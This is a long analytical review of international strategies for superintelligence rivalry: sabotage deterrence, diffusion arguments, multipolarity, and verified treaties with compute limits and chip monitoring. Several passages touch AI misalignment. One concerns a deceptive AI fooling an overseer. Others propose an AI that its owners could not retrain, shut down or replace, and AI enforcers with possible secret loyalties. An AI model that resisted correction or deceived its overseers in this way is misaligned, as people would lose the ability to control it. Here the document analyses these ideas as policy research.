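A recognised line is of little use if a rival can cross it in secret. This is the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres but not algorithms, which also affect progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 when it released R1, a model built for much less money than leading American ones. Research is spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough may come faster than analysts can interpret the signs. A rival may also mistake monitoring for an attempt to steal its technology.

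Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attacks. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it is too late. Knowing this, each government may also fear that the other will attack on suspicion alone, and so decide to attack first. Mazarr quotes RAND researchers who had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

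Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence in general. They say governments would be frightened and badly informed without MAIM too, and that talks and inspections would at least improve their information. That is a fair defense of the inspections, but under MAIM, governments would also prepare attacks and decide in advance what would justify one, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

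An intelligence explosion that ran on software alone would be the hardest to observe. Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can put a better AI system to work on the next one almost immediately. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, estimate that once AI can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers. The company would not need a new building for them. A data centre where AI was designing its own successor might look much the same to a satellite as one that was answering customers' questions.

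Companies use their newest systems internally before they release them, so Chan and colleagues think that substantial automation could happen without outsiders knowing. The most useful evidence would be the share of research that AI contributes, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how a company divides its computing power between experiments and AI researchers. Companies hold these figures, but current laws do not adequately require companies to report them. A government would struggle to reassure a rival about a model it did not know existed, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without better information, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before its own government knew about it.

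Other methods might help. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for finding hidden computing capacity, including satellite surveillance, monitoring of power consumption, signals intelligence and protection for whistleblowers. Most of the technical methods would locate chips without revealing what the chips were doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) focuses more on people. Intelligence agencies would identify researchers likely to join a covert project, look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and interview the researchers and those close to them. A source inside the company would probably be more useful than any satellite for detecting a software explosion.

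The trailing state might therefore be able to follow its rival's progress quite well for as long as laboratories remain easy to penetrate. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review from December 2025, expects China to track American progress closely and to notice an intelligence explosion that takes months or years. Understanding its significance would be harder. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. China's leaders could then have accurate intelligence about an American project and still not consider it urgent.

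*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because the threat is believable only if the state can see when its rival crosses the line, and it needs the inspections to see that. The state could instead threaten something unconnected with dangerous AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist what looked like blackmail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because governments can choose to increase both visibility and their capacity for sabotage. States have tolerated surveillance before. American and Russian arms treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. But those treaties covered weapons that both governments owned, and a company would find it much harder to accept foreign agents reading its research.

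### Stopping the project in time

A state that saw its rival cross the line would still have to stop the project. Deterrence theorists distinguish between *denial*, which persuades a rival that its attempt will fail, and *punishment*, which makes the rival suffer even if the attempt succeeds. Denial is usually safer. MAIM begins as denial, but according to MIRI's essay, sabotage would probably only delay a determined state. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, a famous cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis also took part in war games in which the American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. These games are a small sample and show only what the players thought plausible.

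A state that thinks it is racing for permanent security may accept a delay caused by sabotage. Its rival would then have to threaten punishment, and the risk of war would rise. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to hit them is not believable.

Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is valuable in itself. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend time and money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. If it fortified its project and refused all talks, others would know what it intended and could prepare. Delaney adds that China might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust that model with military tasks, which would make it harder to turn a lead in AI into a decisive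 advantage.

A state able to sabotage a rival's AI project might still not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 review of US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Covert sabotage is attractive because it seems less likely to provoke such a response, but it may not remain possible. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend deterrence over racing but worry that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage impractical. If projects could also resist cyberattacks, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

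How long a rival would have to respond depends on how fast a recursion would run. Abecassis feared that it might be too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. More recently, Chan and colleagues estimated from limited historical data that if AI took over all AI research and no new bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks. On these figures, a rival would have time to notice and respond, but the leader would pull away faster with every month the rival hesitated. The leader would also have a reason to hurry because, as Mazarr notes, a state that reached superintelligence before a rival attacked could prevent the attack.

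### A reward for restraint

Someone who threatens to attack unless a rival stops must also convince the rival that stopping will keep it safe. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the first RAND commentary on MAIM, found that it offers little such assurance. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote the commentary, a state that halted its own AI development would suffer "essentially the same costs" as one whose project a rival had sabotaged. Both would lose the project, so the state might as well continue and risk sabotage.

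Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would threaten sabotage over especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A country that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its AI industry. This gives countries a reason to avoid them, but only if a rival can tell a recursion from ordinary research. Otherwise, the rival may attack the restrained country too.

Restraint would also have to be mutual. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. If China were worried enough to risk sabotage, it would probably accept limits on its own AI too, which would make a bargain easier. But the rest of the strategy might put Beijing off. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want the United States to control the spread of advanced chips and stay competitive in AI. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent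 AI*, a 2025 essay arguing for MAIM, calls for greater American cyberattack capabilities and a clear warning that rival bids for superintelligence will provoke retaliation. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the rules would apply mainly to them.

A country with little AI of its own gains even less from restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Russia might prefer to start a war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that danger unless it also gave Russia some reason to feel safe.

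### A forecast, a recommendation and an alternative

Supporters of MAIM both predict it and recommend it. In the TIME essay, they expect it to become "the default regime", and a commenter on the forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that the paper presented a desired outcome as inevitable. The prediction and the recommendation need separate arguments, because states may start sabotaging each other's projects even if this makes everyone less safe, and they may fail to do so even if it would be wise.

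Delaney has estimated how likely the prediction is to hold if the United States leads. China would have to expect that a sole American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless (70 percent likely). It would then have to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, a substantial chance given that Delaney had written eight months earlier that mutual sabotage probably would not work. But the estimate covers slowdowns caused by attacks as well as by threats, so it includes cases in which deterrence has already failed. Delaney thinks that whether the arrangement would then last for years depends mainly on verification.

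RAND's researchers would prepare for the danger in nearly the opposite way. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep up in AI development. The United States would also disperse, conceal and fortify its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to destroy it in a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want more resilient AI infrastructure, together with defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

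Mazarr thinks fortifying data centres would be stabilising, while Hendrycks thinks it would provoke rivals. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that would let one country dominate. If so, attacking data centres would achieve little, and protecting them would calm both sides. But if a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could produce a sudden and decisive lead, a rival would see that protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr concedes that beliefs matter here as much as facts, and that leaders on either side might act very differently if they came to expect a single decisive moment.

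## The view that several AI powers can coexist because no lead will be decisive

Other writers go further than Mazarr and think that several AI powers could coexist without threats of sabotage, because no lead would let one of them control the rest. Some point to how slowly economies and armies adopt new technology, and others to the resistance that a state seeking dominance would meet from third countries. A separate argument is that several AI powers would be safer than one, which could be true even if a decisive lead were possible.

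### Why inventing AI is not enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI will change the world over decades, as people build products from it, learn to use them and reorganise their work. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply a minor effect. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is a product that uses it. Early adopters make simple apps with the editor, and much later people may expect software tailored to each of them.

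A better model does little to speed up the later stages of putting a technology to use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Similarly, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. By the same reasoning, a state whose AI designed a superb missile in a week would still have to order it, build factories for it and train soldiers to use it, which would give its rivals time to respond.

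The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied this idea to rivalry between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Ding argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it widely through their economies, whether or not they invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but American firms spread machine tools and new manufacturing methods across many more industries.

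Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that AI will produce a decisive strategic advantage. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, by Sam Roggeveen, quotes his reasons. Wang says Chinese models are behind American ones "but not by years", so if an American laboratory reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow soon after. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Wang thinks the United States needs more electricity, a revived manufacturing base, and companies and workers that know how to use AI. Otherwise, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint.

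Roggeveen accepts the comparison with the bomb but draws a narrower conclusion. The Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. In the Cold War it mattered much less who came second, third or fourth. The value of a lead in AI may therefore depend on whether the United States and China are already fighting for survival or only competing for advantage.

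Slow adoption gives followers time, but it does not rule out dominance, because a country that adopted AI much faster than others could build an industrial lead that lasted for generations. Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in 2026 that there are three AI races: to develop the most advanced models, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. It thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two. Coexistence is easier if different countries lead in different races. If one country led in all three, Ding's argument would be a reason to expect its power to grow.

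### What the progress of 2026 does to this argument

The economic evidence still looked fairly normal in May, when Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted that US growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Employment was rising even among radiologists, whose jobs had seemed especially easy to automate. In November, Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

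AI itself advanced much faster. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AI timelines in 2026?* lists a surge in AI revenue and an OpenAI breakthrough in mathematics, but also AI's continuing difficulty running a business. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in their guide that no new breakthrough should count against their thesis, because the thesis is about how quickly AI changes society rather than how quickly AI improves. By that standard, the mathematics breakthrough is only weak evidence against them. The revenue is stronger evidence, since it shows that customers are adopting and paying for AI.

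Automated AI research is the biggest challenge to this view. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lay outside the technology. In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was more cautious. He said their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by AI improving itself. People who believe in a decisive lead are predicting that kind of break.

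He and his colleagues doubt that the event is close. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by the most advanced AI agents. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks where success is easy to check, at which it has improved rapidly. But an AI company can improve its models without agents that write good papers. Much of that work is programming and experiments with measurable results, and AI already does a growing share of it at Anthropic.

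In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people were using the idea of slow adoption to excuse models that lacked the abilities to be useful. He reasoned that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and that an AI with the same skills should fit in even faster because it could read all of a company's files and messages in minutes. If Patel is right, adoption has been slow because AI has not been good enough, and will speed up sharply once it is good enough.

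Rivalry could also remove some of the obstacles to adopting AI. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes the American and Chinese governments in the *AI 2027* scenario setting up special economic zones, free of some of the rules that slow adoption elsewhere. A government that feared defeat would probably approve a new weapon faster than a hospital approves new software.

The argument that slow adoption will keep any lead from being decisive is convincing for factories, hospitals and most weapons, but much less so for cyberattacks. A state can use AI to find flaws in a rival's computer systems without building a factory or reorganising its economy first. If such an attack could disable the rival's defences, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection.

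### How other countries could resist

Even a state with no equal cannot make everyone obey. In the 1990s the United States could not persuade India and Pakistan to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or stop them from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2021 it left Afghanistan after twenty years of war, and the Taliban returned to power. Governments commit only part of their strength to most wars, so the side with better technology often doesn't win. Other states may also join forces against one that seems about to dominate, a response political scientists call *balancing*.

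The leading AI powers depend on other countries for hardware. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, and many of the best chips come from Taiwan. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson proposes a way for democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use this leverage. Davidson bases the plan on the expectation that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that the United States might then produce as much as 99 percent of the world's output.

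Davidson thinks these countries would find it very hard to catch up by building leading models of their own, so they should help the United States compete with China and insist on access to the best American AI in return, including for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead and use Chinese AI. They could make themselves harder to abandon by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and becoming important customers. Later they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the agreement.

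Access to AI might be enough to keep other countries prosperous. AI creates economic value only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and established customers, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies also competed on price, much of the profit would go to the countries that used AI rather than the one that developed it. This part of the plan relies on the same facts as the argument from adoption, and would fail if robots and AI quickly replaced foreign factories and experts.

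As a fallback, Davidson wants the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, but no future president could use the AI for conquest. This promise would bind only if Americans could not retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it, which Davidson concedes might seem insane to them. Other countries would struggle to verify the promise because they would have to judge whether the AI could withstand everything its owners might try. Davidson compares this to predicting the winner of a civil war.

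The plan is a way to prevent a decisive lead, so it would be unnecessary if such a lead were impossible. It also depends on governments acting early, since their leverage shrinks as the leader pulls ahead. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that most advanced economies outside the United States and China do not understand how fast AI is moving and are already handling their position badly. He recommends that they look for bottlenecks, meaning industries that stand between AI progress and its real-world effects, and build their economic and foreign policy around them.

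Acting together would be even harder. A reader of Davidson's plan asked whether the middle powers would remain a bloc or make separate deals with Washington, and each would be tempted to make its own deal. Some could not credibly threaten to change sides. Taiwan, for example, makes the most important chips but can hardly offer to ally with Beijing. Chatham House sees a different trend, in which governments that distrust both the United States and China pay more for AI they control themselves. That might eventually produce more AI powers, although Chatham House calls its projections speculative and still puts the two countries firmly ahead.

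### Whether many would be safer than one

A sole AI power would have the same weakness as Bostrom's singleton, since nothing outside it could correct it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that one organisation with supreme power would attract ruthless people to the top, and might impose its values on everyone permanently. It would probably also test its AI less thoroughly than many competing organisations, and so be easier for a deceptive AI to fool. Davidson thinks several powers would let people compare different ways of governing a society with advanced AI. Both accept that having several powers has drawbacks, including a higher risk of war, pressure to hand decisions to AI, and more actors able to make biological weapons.

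The most precise version of the argument is about the AI systems themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine many systems, each with a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, and argue that people could survive among them if the friendly ones amounted to a "critical mass".

The chance of safety depends heavily on the critical mass of friendly systems needed to protect people. Suppose there are 100 independent systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being friendly. If five friendly systems are enough, the chance of safety is about 98 percent. If twenty are needed, it falls to about 0.2 percent, far worse than the 10 percent chance with a single system. Adding more systems brings the friendly share closer to a tenth, so it makes people safer only if less than a tenth is enough. An unfriendly majority that cooperated, or that controlled most of the computers and weapons, could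 easily outmatch the rest.

Copies of one model also share its flaws, so two rival AI clans would give humanity two chances at a friendly AI rather than a hundred. If each clan again has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, there is a 1 percent chance that both are, an 18 percent chance that exactly one is, and an 81 percent chance that neither is. People's chance of safety rises from 10 to 19 percent if one friendly clan is enough to protect them, but falls to 1 percent if they need both. The two chances may not be independent, because laboratories use similar methods, and a company that trains its model on a rival's outputs may copy the rival's flaws.

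Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many systems but are not confident that many would survive. In their model of lag, attack and defence, someone who expects the second system to be months behind and an attack to take only days might put the chance that one system defeats the rest at 92 percent or more. They also admit that if wars between AI systems were frequent enough, gambling once on a single system could be safer. Plurality may therefore be desirable but unlikely to last, so they look for ways to make it more likely.

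### A forecast to 2050, and the case for parity

ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026) makes a more political argument for two powers instead of one. ISS African Futures is a programme of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation. The programme puts the American lead over China at seven months, or 2.7 percent in model performance, and calls this parity. The United States used nuclear weapons only while no other country had them. After the Soviet Union caught up, the two powers deterred each other and eventually built a system to limit the spread of the bomb. The programme thinks that AI governance also needs both the United States and China to take part, and that this probably requires parity.

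ISS African Futures' *Global Power Shifts*, updated in August 2026, contains the programme's forecasts of the wider balance of power. It uses International Futures, a computer model from the University of Denver, and four scenarios that differ in how connected the world remains and how far governments pursue sustainability. In the Sustainable World scenario, countries cooperate on growth, equality and the environment. In Growth World, the United States and China strike a grand bargain and put income first. In Divided World, countries turn to nationalism, and in World at War, rivalry between the United States and China leads to a series of conflicts but no world war.

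| Scenario | World economy in 2050 (US$ trillion) | When China passes the United States on the Global Power Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable World | 231 | 2040 |
| Growth World | roughly the same | 2040 |
| Divided World | 186 | about 2037 |
| World at War | 152 | 2035 |

The Global Power Index combines economic size, military spending, technology, alliances and other sources of power, using weights chosen by experts. On a simpler index, which gives equal weight to embassies, military spending, nuclear weapons, trade and wealth, China does not overtake the United States before 2050 in any scenario. On both indices, the United States and China remain the two most powerful countries throughout, and India is strong enough to tip the balance if it sided fully with either.

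War would leave China's economy 60 percent larger than America's in 2050, compared with 22 percent in the programme's standard forecast. This is partly because the model assumes that the United States restricts immigration and its population starts to shrink early. But nearly every country would do worse in absolute terms, and military spending would rise from 2.2 percent of world output in 2025 to 6.2 percent.

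These forecasts do not test whether rivalry in AI makes the world safer. The model represents technology mainly through investment in information and communication equipment, and it cannot predict what leaders will decide. ISS African Futures treats AI as an uncertainty that could upset all four scenarios. The worst of the four is the one dominated by rivalry between the United States and China, so ISS African Futures is making a case for parity combined with cooperation.

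The evidence for parity is weak too. Two countries can have models of similar quality while one has, by Parrack's estimate, about nine times as much computing power. Nuclear restraint also began before parity. The United States used no nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had them, and it still had many more than the Soviet Union during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. By then, however, the Soviet Union had enough weapons to make an American attack extremely dangerous. A seven-month gap in model performance is weak evidence of whether China could do the same with AI.

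## The view that only an enforced agreement is stable

Even if the United States and China were evenly matched, neither could be sure that this would last. Either might find a faster way to improve its AI, or suspect the other of having found one. Supporters of an enforced agreement therefore think an informal balance is temporary at best. They want rivals either to accept limits that each side can verify, or to develop the most advanced AI together so that they no longer race each other.

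In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The halt would therefore have to cover the whole world. They want it to last, possibly for decades, until researchers can make superintelligence safe, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

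### Three designs

The United States and China would lead MIRI's treaty and form its Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

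The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses.

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

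The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover some models that already existed in 2025. Developers could still use those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an illegal training run on undeclared chips would be very slow, taking a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

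Companies can also improve AI by finding better algorithms, so the treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project by other means. This resembles MAIM, except that governments would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation. Concentrating chips in a few known places would also make them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable.

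The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, wants to slow AI down without stopping it for good. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action through a story in which a US–China deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

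*A short summary of AI 2040* explains that the two governments begin by declaring their computing infrastructure and halting all new training while they negotiate. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the next stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on AI's abilities, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to research how to make superintelligence safe.

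Several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, and each government would regulate its own companies. The companies would have to publish their training methods, a rule the project calls "total research transparency", but would keep their finished models and their customers' conversations private. Other countries with major AI programmes or a role in making chips would eventually join.

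Plan A's penalty for a breach is *Mutually Assured Compute Destruction*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could easily destroy the other's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the deal collapsed after years of construction, a new race would begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. Destroying the new data centres would instead return both countries to roughly where they started.

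In *Idea*, which Forethought published as *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes something much shorter. Governments would define in advance the technical benchmarks that mark the start of an intelligence explosion, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had met them. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and hold an international convention, open to countries that verifiably paused too. The delegates would discuss the danger of an AI takeover, how to keep a democracy with an automated army democratic, who may claim resources in space, and what people owe to AI systems that might be sentient.

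A country that kept developing AI would forfeit its say in the new rules. Apart from this, the convention is a way of writing an agreement, and the agreement itself would still need limits, inspectors and penalties. MacAskill sees an advantage in waiting for the threshold, because advanced AI could by then help the delegates deliberate. Scher and colleagues think waiting is dangerous because nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire a dangerous ability. A month is also very little time to negotiate a treaty, unless governments have prepared most of it beforehand.

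### Checking compliance

Both MIRI's treaty and Plan A require each side to know what the other's computers are doing. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. With a serious effort, they could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years.

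The simplest check is to count chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so auditors could follow new chips from the factory. They could trace older ones through sales records and electricity use. The AI Futures Project expects such a search to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A count can reveal a missing shipment or an undeclared cluster, but it can't show what the chips are doing.

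Progress in algorithms makes counting chips less useful every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. On that trend, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years and 14 in six, which is below the treaty's 16-chip limit. A single discovery can also cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is their main reason for proposing to ban research as well as large training runs. Plan A would publish much of the research that MIRI wants to ban.

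Inspectors inside a data centre can also check whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one, and compare the training code with a list of permitted techniques. But they cannot inspect a site that nobody has found. As algorithms improve, a training run of a size that was harmless when the treaty began could produce a dangerous model, so the treaty's technical body would have to test new models and lower the limits. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used it, which would be much more intrusive.

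Chips could also do part of the inspectors' work. *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip with a second processor attached, sealed in a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The added processor could certify what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules, which governments could update as algorithms improved. But better algorithms would also make chips without the added processor more useful to a cheat, so governments would still have to track those chips.

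A government might suspect its rival of building a secret way into the processor. Aarne and Petrie point to old suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the processor together and justify every design choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. The second processor might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

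Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance would be over 99 percent. Sampling is therefore good at exposing someone who is secretly equipping a large data centre, but poor at preventing theft, because a spy might need to alter only one device to copy a powerful model.

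### If the deal breaks down

If auditors found 98.5 percent of the chips, China or the United States could still be hiding the other 1.5 percent. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using those hidden chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, and Kokotajlo adds that it could not keep pace with the open projects. These are good arguments for the first few years. After that, their strength depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and under Plan A the secret project could read about every improvement.

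Plan A therefore needs to finish its work within a decade or two. It also predicts that treaties will eventually fail. The START treaties lasted about thirty years before the final one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. Plan A treats a complete halt as too likely to end in another dangerous race. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) reports that Plan A's authors put the chance of their own deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent.

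MIRI's president, Nate Soares, doubts that the extra time would be well used. In a reaction that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Soares expects people who work with AI on AI safety to convince themselves of wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because what it revealed might persuade governments to shut down AI development. The choice between Plan A and a complete halt thus depends on how long a treaty could last and whether expert-level AI would help make superintelligence safe.

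If the agreement collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed, Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore run 25 times faster in 2033, taking about two weeks, and would take less than a day in 2040. A government that feared its rival would start one would be tempted to go first.

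The plan to destroy data centres is supposed to remove this temptation, but Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. The same fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could keep China from punishing the violation.

Punishment would also leave China further behind. Davidson calculates from the project's figures that China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after the destruction, when both would be left with older chips from storage. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, and it could expect the United States to do the same in return. By then, that would mean destroying most of both economies.

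Davidson leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and improving software slowly, partly because governments could change course later. They could build more data centres, but would be reluctant to demolish existing ones. This approach would also leave less computing power available for a sudden race. Its drawbacks are that software is easier to steal than hardware, and that the resulting AI might reason in ways that people find harder to read.

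### AI as the enforcer

Advanced AI might solve part of this problem by making promises harder to break. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms control and let countries make binding commitments. A leader who has promised to punish a violation may lose the nerve to do it, or lose an election to someone who never agreed with the promise. If a jointly designed AI controlled the punishment, neither would matter. Davidson suggests that governments could eventually program highly reliable AI systems to bomb a violator's data centres without human approval.

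Plan A ends with a similar transfer of power. Once everyone was very confident that AI systems were safe, perhaps around 2040, governments would give them the final say over nuclear weapons and a few other matters. Presidents and party leaders would still make policy, but the AI would refuse if one of them ordered a nuclear launch as part of a coup.

Both countries would have to trust such an enforcer almost completely. They would need to know that its actual goal was to uphold the treaty, that no company or government had trained it to favour one side, and that nobody could later deceive, retrain or disable it. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that publishing training methods would make secret loyalties much harder to insert. But Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can yet predict with certainty how an AI will act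 in situations unlike its training. Before the countries could trust an AI enforcer, researchers would have to solve much of the problem that the treaty was meant to give them time to solve.

Two rivals who could not agree on one enforcer might each build their own. They would then have to decide whether both AIs must agree before either can act. Suppose each AI has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 10 percent chance of missing a real violation, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree, the chance of a false attack is only 0.01 percent a year, but 19 percent of violations go unpunished. If either can act alone, only 1 percent of violations go unpunished, but the chance of a false attack rises to about 2 percent a year. That is a very high risk when the punishment is the loss of most of an economy. Requiring both to agree also lets a cheating government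 protect itself by building an enforcer that never agrees to punish it.

### Signing away a lead

The state that is ahead has the most to lose from an agreement. The METR researcher says total transparency would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, and its AI companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. The researcher expects governments to settle for a more limited system that lets outside auditors see what companies will not publish. Davidson worries that if Plan A collapsed, China would start the next race with the best algorithms and far more computing power, and might win it.

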